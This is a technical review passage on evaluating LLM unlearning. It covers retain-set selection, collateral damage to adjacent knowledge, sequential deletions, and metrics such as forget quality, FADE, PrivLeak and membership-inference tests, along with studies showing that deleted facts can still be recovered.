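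### Questions with the same sentence structure

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tried to separate these kinds of closeness. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten well-known people and tested three groups of retained questions. If the forget set includes a question about when J. K. Rowling was born, the first group has questions about people linked to her, such as the actress Emma Watson. The second covers people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain, and the third uses the same sentence structure for unrelated people, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?" *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) finds the same three types of test set in earlier research.

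To compare sentence structures, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and calculated

$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one question into the other, and $|s|$ is a question's length. Turning "When was {X} born?" into "Where was {X} born?" takes two changes, and the longer question has 19 characters, so their similarity is 0.89. A score of at least 0.75 counted as the same structure. Questions in the other two groups had to score 0.4 or less against the forget set, so they were related to it only by subject.

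Chang and Lee kept only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, leaving 150 to 212 in each group. They tuned the methods to forget similar amounts and used no retain term. Their utility score is the plain average of four measures: word overlap, the probability of the right answer, similarity in meaning to the original model's reply, and agreement with the true answer. The table shows the percentage drop in this score.

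| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42.3 | 42.9 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 42.8 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| Refusal training | 72.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

GA and NPO damaged knowledge of a retained person almost equally whether that person was linked to a forgotten one or only shared their profession. Sharing a sentence structure with the forget set added about nine points to the loss, and the damage was greatest for questions that shared both structure and subject with it. This is consistent with how GA works in a simple classifier, where a step on one input changes another input's scores in proportion to the features they share.

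A question's structure is also linked to the kind of fact it asks for, since every question of the form "When was X born?" asks for a birth date. Chang and Lee reworded the retained questions and tested them again. After NPO, the score on the similar group still fell by 57.7 per cent, compared with 48.9 per cent for questions with a different structure. Exact wording therefore can't be the whole cause. The model may have become worse at giving birth dates in general, which would mean it lost a type of knowledge and not just a sentence pattern.

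Chang and Lee state that the same pattern appears on TOFU, but their own scores don't support this, which makes the finding less secure. After GA, utility fell by 35 per cent on TOFU questions with a similar structure and by 42 per cent on other questions about the remaining authors. After NPO, it fell by 61 per cent on both, though each group had only 34 questions.

They also report that similarly structured questions about companies, products and creative works lost far more than those about people. This would suggest that similarity of subject has little effect, but the listed scores for GA and NPO are identical to three decimal places in all four non-human categories. That looks like a copying error, so the comparison needs repeating.

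### Which retained examples protect the rest

Chang and Lee then used each group in turn as the retain data during unlearning. The table gives utility on questions with the same sentence structure. This utility was 0.770 before unlearning.

| Method | No retain data | Trained on linked people | Trained on same profession | Trained on same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with retain loss | 0.375 | 0.287 | 0.239 | 0.535 |
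| GA with KL term | 0.375 | 0.280 | 0.384 | 0.463 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.409 | 0.374 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.370 | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.491 |

Similarly structured questions gave the best protection in three of the four rows. Across all the methods in the study, including refusal training and DPO, they outperformed the other two groups by an average of 14.7 percentage points with the retain loss and 7.35 with the KL term.

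They sometimes protected the other groups too. With the KL term, training on them gave the highest scores on linked people and on people in the same profession, for both GA and NPO. With GA and the retain loss, questions about linked people protected those two groups better. A developer removing facts about people would benefit from including both kinds of question.

Some kinds of retain data led to more damage than using none. GA with a retain loss on people in the same profession scored 0.239 on similarly structured questions, compared with 0.375 for GA alone. This may be because Chang and Lee kept the amount of forgetting similar across runs. A retain loss can slow forgetting, so a run with one may need more or larger updates to forget as much, and these can damage knowledge the retain data doesn't cover.

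Closely related examples also worked slightly better than general text in *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026). Replacing a purpose-built set of neighbouring facts with general Wikipedia text lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.584 to 0.564 with GA and a retain loss, and from 0.616 to 0.603 with GA and a KL term.

Sentence structure may also affect whether deleted facts return. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, further training on similarly structured data brings them back even when the topics don't overlap.

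### Retained questions beside forgotten ones

A model can answer a retained question correctly on its own and fail when the same prompt also contains a forget question. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, tested this on TOFU by pairing one question of each kind in both orders. They averaged the retained question's score over the two orders, did the same for the forget question, and took the difference:

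$$\mathrm{SEPS}=\max(\mathrm{RIS}-\mathrm{FIS},\,0).$$

Here RIS is the average score on the retained question, and FIS is the average score on the forget question. A score of 1 would mean the model answers every retained question perfectly and reveals nothing about the forget set. Even a retrained model would probably score well below 1, because its wrong answers would share some words with the right ones.

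After Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 1 per cent of the authors using NPO with a retain loss, its utility on single questions was 0.72. Its SEPS score was only 0.03, because its retained answers were about as bad as its forgotten ones when a prompt contained both kinds of question. With GA and NPO, adding a forget question to the prompt lowered the score on the retained question to the level of a forget question asked alone.

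Refusal training failed in another way. Given two forget questions together, the model often answered the first, and did so more accurately than it answered the second of two retained questions. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to training on single questions and propose training on prompts that mix forget and retained questions. The best existing method, refusal training with the answer-preservation loss, scored 0.28.

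Ordinary conversations mix subjects, so utility scores from isolated questions probably overstate how well an unlearned model serves its users. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues, also deals with overlap between forget and retain questions.

### Gaps that broad tests miss

A model's score on a general test can stay almost level while its knowledge of one small subject is badly damaged. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) call such losses "knowledge holes" in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. Ataee and Triantafillou designed their evaluation framework, TRIAGE, to look for damage close to the forget set by dividing the test material into forget, adjacent and generic parts. They applied it to 12 methods and four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

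For hazardous knowledge, the forget questions come from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The adjacent questions come from MMLU's sections on virology, college biology and computer security, and the generic questions come from the rest of MMLU. The table gives the percentage fall in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Forget | Adjacent | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4 | 27.9 | 1.5 |
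| NPO | 29.4 | 16.4 | 4.3 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 22.9 | 7.5 |
| DPO | 9.3 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| GA | 55.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Gradient difference | 55.1 | 59.0 | 63.5 |

RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representations of the forget set, lowered accuracy on the whole of MMLU only from 0.663 to 0.643. But on MMLU's 100 computer security questions, the model got 58 right after RMU, compared with 82 after ATU, a method that left the model practically unchanged. This gap has little effect on the overall score because 100 questions are a small part of MMLU.

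GA reduced accuracy on everything to roughly the level of guessing, 0.25. It appears to have harmed adjacent knowledge slightly more than the knowledge it was meant to remove, but adjacent accuracy had further to fall, having started at 0.76 compared with 0.57 for forget accuracy. Because the model had collapsed, there is little evidence here about which knowledge GA damages first.

NPO was more selective than GA, but Ataee and Triantafillou gave NPO's KL retain term a weight of 50 and GA's a weight of 1. NPO's advantage could therefore come largely from the stronger retain term.

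NPO's damage was also concentrated in computer security. On a larger set of adjacent questions, the model got 58 of 100 computer security questions right after NPO, compared with 82 after ATU. Its scores after NPO and ATU were nearly the same in college biology (110 and 111 of 144) and virology (89 and 88 of 166). NPO also removed more of the hazardous knowledge in computer security. The model's accuracy on the cybersecurity forget questions fell from 0.44 to 0.28, close to guessing, while its accuracy on the biology ones fell only from 0.70 to 0.53. Adjacent knowledge may have survived in biology mainly because so much of the hazardous knowledge survived too.

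### Changes in the weights near the forget set

TRIAGE also measures how unlearning changes the model internally. For a set of texts $C$, the sensitivity of weight $\theta_i$ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

A high value means that a small change to the weight would have a large effect on how well the model predicts those texts. The *Concept Fisher* shift, or CoFi shift, compares the list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

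$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C)=100\times\frac{\|\hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\|}{\|\hat F(C;\theta)\|}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights with sensitivities of 4 and 3, and unlearning lowers the second sensitivity to 2.5. The original sensitivities form a vector of length 5 and the change has length 0.5, so the shift is 10 per cent.

If unlearning mainly affected its target, the shift would be larger on forget text than on adjacent text. The difference between these two shifts is the *adjacency gap*. The table gives the shifts for Llama-3.1-8B, with Wikipedia text as the generic material.

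| Method | Forget text | Adjacent text | Generic text | Adjacency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | +1.0 |
| NPO | 6.1 | 12.2 | 1.9 | −6.2 |
| DPO | 7.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 | −10.2 |
| GA | 4.2 | 6.9 | 15.3 | −2.7 |

For NPO, this measure contradicts the multiple-choice results. Accuracy fell more on forget questions than on adjacent ones, but sensitivity changed about twice as much on adjacent text as on forget text. The estimate for adjacent text is noisy (12.2 ± 5.1), but the adjacency gap stayed negative when Ataee and Triantafillou varied the number of texts and the group of weights in a separate check on the biology data. Across the 12 methods, the adjacency gap had almost no correlation with the corresponding gap in accuracy (−0.13).

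CoFi is measured on running text, where the model must predict every token, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to rank four options. NPO could therefore have ruined the model's predictions on ordinary biology or programming text without changing many of those rankings.

The perplexity results support this explanation. After NPO, perplexity rose by a factor of about $10^{30}$ on adjacent text, nearly as much as on forget text, but only by a factor of 1.1 on Wikipedia. The figure for adjacent text is an average over the two subjects, so one of them could account for most of it. Even so, the model could no longer usefully predict text in at least one subject it should have retained, and the multiple-choice results reflected only part of this damage.

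Ataee and Triantafillou are more cautious, writing that their comparison doesn't establish that the adjacency gap predicts damage to behaviour. CoFi might detect internal changes that don't immediately affect answers, or the questions might miss real damage. A change in sensitivity also doesn't show that the model has lost knowledge, because it could still hold that knowledge and express it differently. They recommend using the measure to choose which models to test further.

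The pattern also depends on the model and the data. RMU affected forget text most on both Llama models, affected adjacent text at least as much as forget text on Zephyr-7B, and changed almost nothing on Qwen3-32B, the largest model. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the biology forget questions was 0.82 before NPO and 0.83 after it. With the Harry Potter books as the forget set, NPO shifted sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B by 13.3 per cent on forget text and by only 0.03 per cent on adjacent text.

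Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the books are easier to isolate because the model learned them in a short fine-tuning run, whereas it learned hazardous knowledge throughout its general training. Their data offer some support for this. They identified the most sensitive weights for each kind of text and counted the overlap. For hazardous knowledge, the forget text shared more of these weights with adjacent text than with generic text on both models they checked. For the books, this pattern was less clear on one model and did not hold on the other. Low damage to adjacent knowledge when unlearning the books may therefore not carry over to unlearning knowledge from general training.

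### Larger forget sets

On TOFU, larger deletions do not consistently do more damage. Jeung and colleagues measured utility on retained questions after Llama-2-7B had forgotten 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors in the dataset. The last method in the table trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given a forget example.

| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA with retain loss | 0.704 | 0.106 | 0.526 |
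| GA with KL term | 0.711 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.720 | 0.547 | 0.452 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.715 | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Even probabilities with retain loss | 0.717 | 0.677 | 0.697 |

Utility fell steadily with NPO as the deletion grew. The method that aims for even probabilities lost little utility at any size, so a larger deletion doesn't have to cause serious damage. That method gives the model a fixed target, so training can stop changing the model once it reaches the target.

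The small deletions look safer partly because they removed less of the targeted knowledge. Jeung and colleagues scored forgetting from 0 to 1. When the forget set grew from 1 to 5 per cent of the data, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.91 for GA with a retain loss and from 0.64 to 0.83 for NPO with a retain loss. A smaller forget set also means fewer updates in each pass through the data.

The rise in utility under GA as the forget set grows from 5 to 10 per cent is harder to explain. Refusal training and DPO showed the same rise when they used a retain loss. The usual procedure adds one retain pair for each forget pair, so a larger forget set means training on more retained answers. But the versions with a KL term would have had the same extra data, and their utility stayed at or near zero.

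Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on much larger deletions, from 20 to 90 per cent of TOFU. For the largest deletions, they had to give the retain loss far more weight to keep both utility and forget quality acceptable.

These runs are a doubtful guide to large deletions elsewhere, because TOFU's retain set shrinks as its forget set grows. At 10 per cent deletion, there are 400 forget pairs and 3,600 retain pairs. If each forget pair is matched with one retain pair, a full pass uses at most a ninth of the retain set. At 90 per cent the numbers are reversed, and a pass uses each retain pair about nine times on average. Training can then cover nearly everything the model will be tested on about the remaining authors. This isn't possible for a developer who deletes a large body of text from a general model, because the knowledge to keep is still far too large to cover in training.

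Shi, Lee and colleagues, who created the MUSE benchmark, avoided this problem by enlarging the forget set while leaving the retain set alone. They increased the news articles to be forgotten from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and utility fell as the forget set grew.

### Successive requests

When deletion requests arrive one after another, each modifies a model that earlier requests have changed. In another MUSE test, Shi, Lee and colleagues simulated this by unlearning four sets of news articles in turn, each about 0.8 million tokens long. Utility tended to fall as the requests accumulated.

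Small losses compound over repeated deletion requests. If each request removed 1 per cent of the remaining utility, the model would keep 96 per cent after four requests but only 37 per cent after a hundred. A KL retain term may not prevent this. If the developer compares each new model with the one produced by the previous request, the term encourages the new model to keep the damage from earlier requests along with everything else. Using the original model as the reference throughout would avoid that, but the retain data would have to exclude everything deleted since.

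Damage can also appear late, and in knowledge far from what was deleted. In Yuan and colleagues' nine rounds of TOFU deletions, knowledge of real authors and world facts collapsed while knowledge of the remaining fictional authors was preserved. Maini and colleagues saw knowledge decline in the opposite order during a single deletion. The retain set contained only fictional authors, so the most distant knowledge had no protection, which probably explains the difference.

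Two benchmarks from 2026 test repeated deletion, both on models that take images as well as text. *ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 fictional people with medical reports or employment contracts. A model receives 100 deletion requests in a row, each covering seven people. After every request, the benchmark tests whether the model has forgotten those seven. After every ten requests, it also tests what the model still knows about 180 people it should remember.

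Unlearning failed in three ways over long sequences of deletions. Forgotten information came back, retained knowledge deteriorated, and some methods achieved low accuracy on the forget set only because the whole model had broken down. To detect this breakdown, a second language model rated the fluency of the replies from 0 to 2, regardless of whether they were true.

Wang and colleagues also measure how stable retained knowledge is. If $A_b$ is the accuracy on retained people after the $b$-th batch of ten requests, and there are $B$ batches, their *retain stability rate* is

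$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=2}^{B}\left|A_b-A_{b-1}\right|.$$

A lower RSR is better, but the rate ignores the direction of each change, so it is useful only alongside the accuracies. Accuracies of 80, 75, 70 and 65 per cent give an RSR of 5 points, and so do accuracies of 80, 75, 80 and 75. A model that collapsed in the first batch and stayed at 25 per cent would have a perfect RSR of zero.

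The other benchmark, *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026), uses 127 real people, animals, buildings, films and other subjects that the models already knew, but has only four successive unlearning requests. Its "forget quality" is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 2, of how well a model refuses to answer, whereas TOFU's is a p-value. With GA, the rating on the first request's questions fell from 0.38 to 0.01 after later requests. This fall doesn't show that the deleted facts returned, because gibberish and invented answers also score zero. GA doesn't teach a model to refuse, so even the first score was low.

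Li, Chi and colleagues argue that models with image input have a weakness that text-only models lack, because their image and language components must stay matched and repeated unlearning in either one can break the match. The damage in both benchmarks could therefore be worse than the same number of requests would cause in a text-only model.

Their proposed solution leaves the original weights unchanged. For each deletion request, they train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse questions about the deleted subjects. A separate commercial model reads each question, identifies its subject and switches on the matching adapter. Questions about anything else go to the original model, which stays undamaged however many deletion requests arrive. But if the separate model can't identify the subject with confidence, the question also goes to the original model, which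 still contains the deleted facts.

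## How to test whether deleted data is still detectable

A model that refuses every question about a deleted subject may still contain the facts. For example, adapters that teach refusals leave the original weights unchanged. How a developer should test a deletion depends on what could go wrong. The unlearned model might respond differently from one retrained without the deleted data, an observer might tell that certain records were in the training data, or someone might recover what the records said.

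| Question | Tests | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model respond like a retrained one? | forget quality, FADE | a retrained model |
| Can an observer tell that the data was used? | membership inference, PrivLeak | a hold-out set and, for PrivLeak, a retrained model |
| Can someone recover the content? | varied questioning, ranking of answers, further training | the original model's results and, ideally, a retrained model's |

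A model's answers can reveal that data was deleted even when they don't reveal the data itself. Suppose unlearning has made a model produce gibberish whenever someone asks about Carmen Montenegro. Nobody can learn her genre from the gibberish, but it shows that something was removed, because a model that had never seen her profile would make a plausible guess. A model retrained without her profile might correctly guess that she writes historical fiction, so one right answer doesn't prove that her record left a trace.

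### From truth ratios to a p-value

To measure *forget quality*, TOFU first calculates the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a paraphrased right one. It does this for every question in the forget set, for both the unlearned model and the retrained one. Deleting two authors gives 40 ratios per model, and deleting twenty gives 400.

The next step is to find what share of each model's ratios lies at or below any given value $x$. If these shares are $F_U(x)$ for the unlearned model and $F_R(x)$ for the retrained one, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between them:

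$$D=\max_x\,|F_U(x)-F_R(x)|.$$

Suppose 24 of the unlearned model's 40 ratios are at or below 0.8, compared with 18 of the retrained model's 40. The gap at 0.8 is then 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and if the gap is no larger anywhere else, $D$ is 0.15. A low truth ratio means the model favours the right answer, so the unlearned model does so more often than it should.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. For two lists of $n$ ratios each, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works out to roughly

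$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2},$$

or 1 if the result is higher than that. In the example, $p$ is about 0.8. This is the forget quality, and it is far above 0.05, the usual threshold for saying that the two models differ.

Maini and colleagues compared ratios instead of raw probabilities because two models retrained with different random seeds can give the same answer different probabilities. They chose the KS test over the t-test because the t-test compares only averages, while the KS test also responds to differences in the spread of the ratios. To check the method, they compared pairs of models retrained after leaving out different shares of the authors. On the forgotten authors, the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. When they compared a retrained model with the original model on 10 per cent of the authors, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

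### What a high p-value leaves open

A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. With 40 questions, the p-value drops below 0.05 only when the gap exceeds about 0.30, so the two models could differ by 12 questions at some value of the ratio and still pass. With 400 questions, a gap of 0.10 is enough to fail. The gap of 0.15 that gave a forget quality of 0.8 with 40 questions would give about 0.0002 with 400. Forget quality therefore can't be compared between forget sets of different sizes, because the same gap is easier to miss on a smaller set.

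The test also ignores which question each ratio came from. If the unlearned model favours the right answer about an author's award, and the retrained model happens to favour the right answer about her parents, the two differences can cancel out. One fully exposed answer among 40 can change the gap by at most 0.025.

Another weakness is that the score depends on the wording of the reference answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent (GA) to make Llama-3.1-8B forget two TOFU authors. Forget quality rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, but the model still recited some of the original answers word for word, including one stating that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues recalculated forget quality using the original answers instead of paraphrases, it dropped drastically,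 and it also dropped in a test with twenty authors.

The test correctly distinguished the model from a retrained one, since a p-value of 10⁻⁵ is still far below 0.05. This example therefore undermines forget quality as a metric less than it seems to, but reading the rise from 10⁻²¹ as progress would be a mistake.

### Comparing whole answers with FADE

Cho and colleagues argue that adding more reference answers wouldn't solve the problem, because deleted content can come back in many different wordings. Their alternative, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), uses no reference answers. The tester draws answers to each question from both models and calculates how much probability each model gives to the other's answers. If $p_R$ and $p_U$ are the retrained and unlearned models' probabilities for an answer $y$ to a question $x$, then

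$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_R}\!\left[\ln\frac{p_R(y\mid x)}{p_U(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_U}\!\left[\ln\frac{p_U(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This is the KL divergence between the two models' answers, summed over both directions. It is zero only if the models match.

In the TOFU data, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer. Suppose that, when asked about his profession, the retrained model answers "videographer" with probability 0.5, answers "dermatologist" with probability 0.4, and refuses with probability 0.1. If the unlearned model gives these replies probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, FADE is about 2.5. A test that looked only for "civil engineer" would find no difference between the models, because neither ever gives that answer.

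Cho and colleagues draw 100 answers per question. Models retrained with different random seeds also differ a little, so they use the FADE between such models as the baseline. None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU came close to this baseline. DPO and NPO often levelled off far above it, and GA and gradient difference moved further away from the retrained model as unlearning went on.

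Cho and colleagues took one retrained model's ten most likely answers to a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, all of them wrong but plausible, and calculated each answer's summed loss under other models.

| Model | Summed loss on the ten answers |
|---|---|
| Two other retrained models | 0.9 to 10.6 |
| DPO | 13.8 to 24.8 |
| NPO | 23.6 to 30.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1,320 to 1,704 |
| GA | 1,608 to 2,112 |

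A summed loss of 25 corresponds to a probability of about one in 70 billion, so even the NPO model would practically never make the guesses that a retrained model makes. Its most likely replies were rambling text about hairdressers and electricians. The DPO model either refused or gave the correct profession. When twenty authors had to be forgotten, a fifth method, inverted hinge loss, came close to the best possible forget quality and preserved the model's utility. However, that model's typical reply to this question was "the" repeated over and over.

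FADE is a strict measure, and a high value doesn't show what is wrong. A polite refusal raises it even if the model reveals nothing. Long gibberish raises it enormously, because losses add up over every token. Cho and colleagues gave all five methods the same learning rate and number of passes, so better-tuned versions might come closer to the baseline. Like forget quality, FADE requires a retrained model.

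The measure also works for image generators, and *TILDE* (2026) has since adopted it for them. When Cho and colleagues asked for a picture in the style of Van Gogh, models retrained without his paintings used a consistent but wrong style, while two unlearning methods produced pictures with no particular style. A classifier that checked for Van Gogh's style did not detect it at least 98 per cent of the time, but anyone who noticed the missing style could tell that the model had unlearned his work.

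### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

*Membership inference* works because training lowers a model's loss on its training examples. An observer gives the model a text, computes the loss from the probability of each token, and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is low.

The average loss is a weak signal, because most words in a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it before. Names, dates and unusual phrases reveal more. *Min-K% Prob*, the test that Lee and colleagues use in MUSE, therefore uses only the least likely tokens. If $E$ is the K per cent of tokens in a text $x$ with the lowest probabilities, the score is their average log-probability:

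$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

With K set to 20, the score for a ten-token sentence depends on its two least likely tokens. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the score is −1.96. A model that wasn't trained on the sentence might give them 0.01 and 0.005, for a score of −4.95. The higher score suggests that the first model was trained on the sentence.

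A score means little by itself because some texts are easier to predict than others. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the forget set with the unseen text in the hold-out set and summarise the comparison as an *AUC* (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forget example is less familiar than a randomly chosen hold-out example, meaning that it has the lower Min-K% score. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the two sets on average.

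Many papers measure AUC in the opposite direction, so a memorised forget set scores near 1. The direction here matches the signs of Lee and colleagues' results.

Suppose three forget examples have scores of −1, −2 and −4, and three hold-out examples have −3, −5 and −6. The forget example has the lower score in only one of the nine pairs (−4 against −3), so the AUC is 0.11. If unlearning lowers the forget scores to −5.5, −8 and −9, that count rises to eight and the AUC to 0.89.

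### PrivLeak and the two ways to miss the target

The first set of scores in this example shows *under-unlearning*: the loss on the forget examples is still lower than on unseen text. The second shows *over-unlearning*, in which the loss has risen above that of unseen text. A retrained model would have an AUC close to 0.5, although chance differences between the forget and hold-out texts can move it slightly. Lee and colleagues' *PrivLeak* score allows for this by measuring the relative difference from the retrained model's AUC:

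$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A PrivLeak score near zero is good. Negative scores indicate under-unlearning and positive ones over-unlearning. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, a PrivLeak of −95.8 per cent means the unlearned model's AUC is 0.47 × (1 − 0.958), or about 0.02. A PrivLeak of +105.8 per cent means it is 0.47 × (1 + 1.058), or about 0.97.

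| PrivLeak | AUC | Forget examples compared with unseen text | Observer's best guess in each pair | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −95.8% | 0.02 | much more familiar | the more familiar text was used | 98% |
| 0% | 0.47 | about the same | the more familiar text was used | 53% |
| +105.8% | 0.97 | much less familiar | the less familiar text was used | 97% |

After severe over-unlearning, an observer who always guessed that the more familiar text in a pair was the deleted one would be wrong in 97 per cent of pairs. But the observer could pick the less familiar text instead and be right in those same pairs. Text that a model predicts far less well than comparable new text stands out just as memorised text does. An observer could find out which rule to use by applying the same unlearning method to another model and checking which rule works there.

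Pushing the loss on the forget set as high as possible is therefore bad for privacy, even though it may look like thorough deletion. In Lee and colleagues' tests, only one of eight methods avoided severe leakage. On TOFU, Dorna and colleagues combined several measures of remaining knowledge into a forgetting score. A retrained model scored 0.31. Refusal training scored only 0.08, so it forgot too little, while gradient difference scored 0.97 and forgot far too much. Both also did badly on privacy, where refusal training scored 0.17 and gradient difference 0.003, compared with 1 for the retrained model.

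Membership tests can also wrongly indicate that a model has forgotten data. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison of how well different scores detect knowledge, Min-K% Prob scored 0.93, compared with 0.79 for ROUGE, but its *robustness* was only 0.52 out of 1. They measured robustness on models that seemed to have forgotten, by compressing the weights to 4 bits each and by training the models on the forget set again to see whether they relearned it faster than a retrained model did. Compression adds no information about the deleted data, so if the data becomes detectable afterwards, the model had retained it and the first result was wrong.

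*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison for models that take images as well as text. Min-K%++, a later variant of the test, scored lowest overall of the 13 measures the paper covered.

### Individuals hidden by the average

Someone who asks for deletion wants to know about their own record, and an average over the forget set may reveal little about it. Suppose a developer deletes 1,000 records. Ten of them remain more familiar to the model than any unseen text, and the other 990 are indistinguishable from unseen text. The AUC is 0.495, close to the 0.5 that perfect deletion would give, even though ten records are still clearly detectable.

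PrivLeak can miss detectable data when errors in opposite directions cancel out. If half the forget examples are more familiar to the model than all the hold-out examples and the other half are less familiar than all of them, the AUC is 0.5. PrivLeak would then be close to zero, even though an observer could identify every deleted record.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests each example separately. The attacker can query only the unlearned model, but knows how the developer trained it and which unlearning method the developer used. The attacker uses the same procedures to train imitations of it, called *shadow models*. Some shadow models learn a particular example and then unlearn it, while others never see it. The attacker compares the real model's output on that example with the outputs of both groups and decides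 which group it fits better.

Naderloui and colleagues look for the examples most likely to leave a trace. Most earlier evaluations tested random examples, many of which the model had barely memorised, so there was little to detect.

They report the share of deleted examples the attacker detects while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of examples the model never trained on. Random guessing would detect 1 per cent. After unlearning with a method based on gradient ascent, their test detected up to 54 per cent of targeted seven-token sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On two sets of small images, it detected at least 20 per cent. If an attacker tested equal numbers of deleted and never-used sequences and detected 54 per cent of the deleted ones, about 98 of every 100 flagged sequences would be deleted ones.

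These figures describe the most vulnerable examples, so they would overstate the risk for a typical record. But those examples are the relevant ones for a privacy guarantee, because the developer owes deletion to everyone who has a right to it. The text experiments used a small version of GPT-2, and training many shadow copies of a modern language model would take far more compute.

Naderloui and colleagues use a second test to measure how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained one. The evaluator tries to tell which of the two models produced an output. Most of the methods they tested did not closely match retraining.

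### Getting the deleted content back

Knowing that a record was in the training data is different from knowing what it said. Researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether users could still extract the deleted content. Microsoft Research presented the work in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026, and Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues report the full results in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026).

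Researchers made Llama-3.2-3B forget two TOFU authors, then asked it about each of the 40 deleted facts in eight ways. A second language model wrote and revised the questions, and a third scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed. Any reply scoring above 0.2 counted as a recovery. AltPO, one of the methods in the table, trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers to the deleted ones.

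| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

By TOFU's standard test, all four models were statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. Yet unlearning lowered the recovery rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. The rate ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, depending on how the questioning was done. The facts recovered also varied from method to method, so a short fixed list of questions would be a poor check.

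The study doesn't establish that three quarters of the deleted facts survived, because it gives no recovery rate for a retrained model. That rate could be well above zero. The threshold of 0.2 is low enough that a wrong answer can exceed it by following TOFU's usual sentence pattern. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge's verdict was right in seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a false answer as a recovery. For example, one model named an architect and a journalist as the parents of the author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer.

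A model may answer a question about deleted data correctly by guessing. In Gupta and colleagues' main example, a SimNPO model gave Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which it could have inferred from his name. Other recoveries are much harder to explain as guesses. For example, the NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing.

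Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered far less, with 33 of 1,116 replies (about 3 per cent) counted as leaks. But the test scored replies by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answer, so it could miss a correct reply in a different language.

Anthropic found similar evidence of hidden knowledge in models that had unlearned hazardous material, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of these models scored about 25 per cent on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, no better than guessing. The researchers then left out the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the options. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Multiple-choice accuracy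 can therefore miss surviving knowledge as well as damage to utility.

Without a retrained model for comparison, it isn't clear how often a model without this knowledge would rank the right answer first just because it sounds plausible. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers returned to first place. So few neurons are unlikely to have held the missing facts. GA, NPO and SimNPO all appeared to block answers in the later layers, after earlier layers had produced them.

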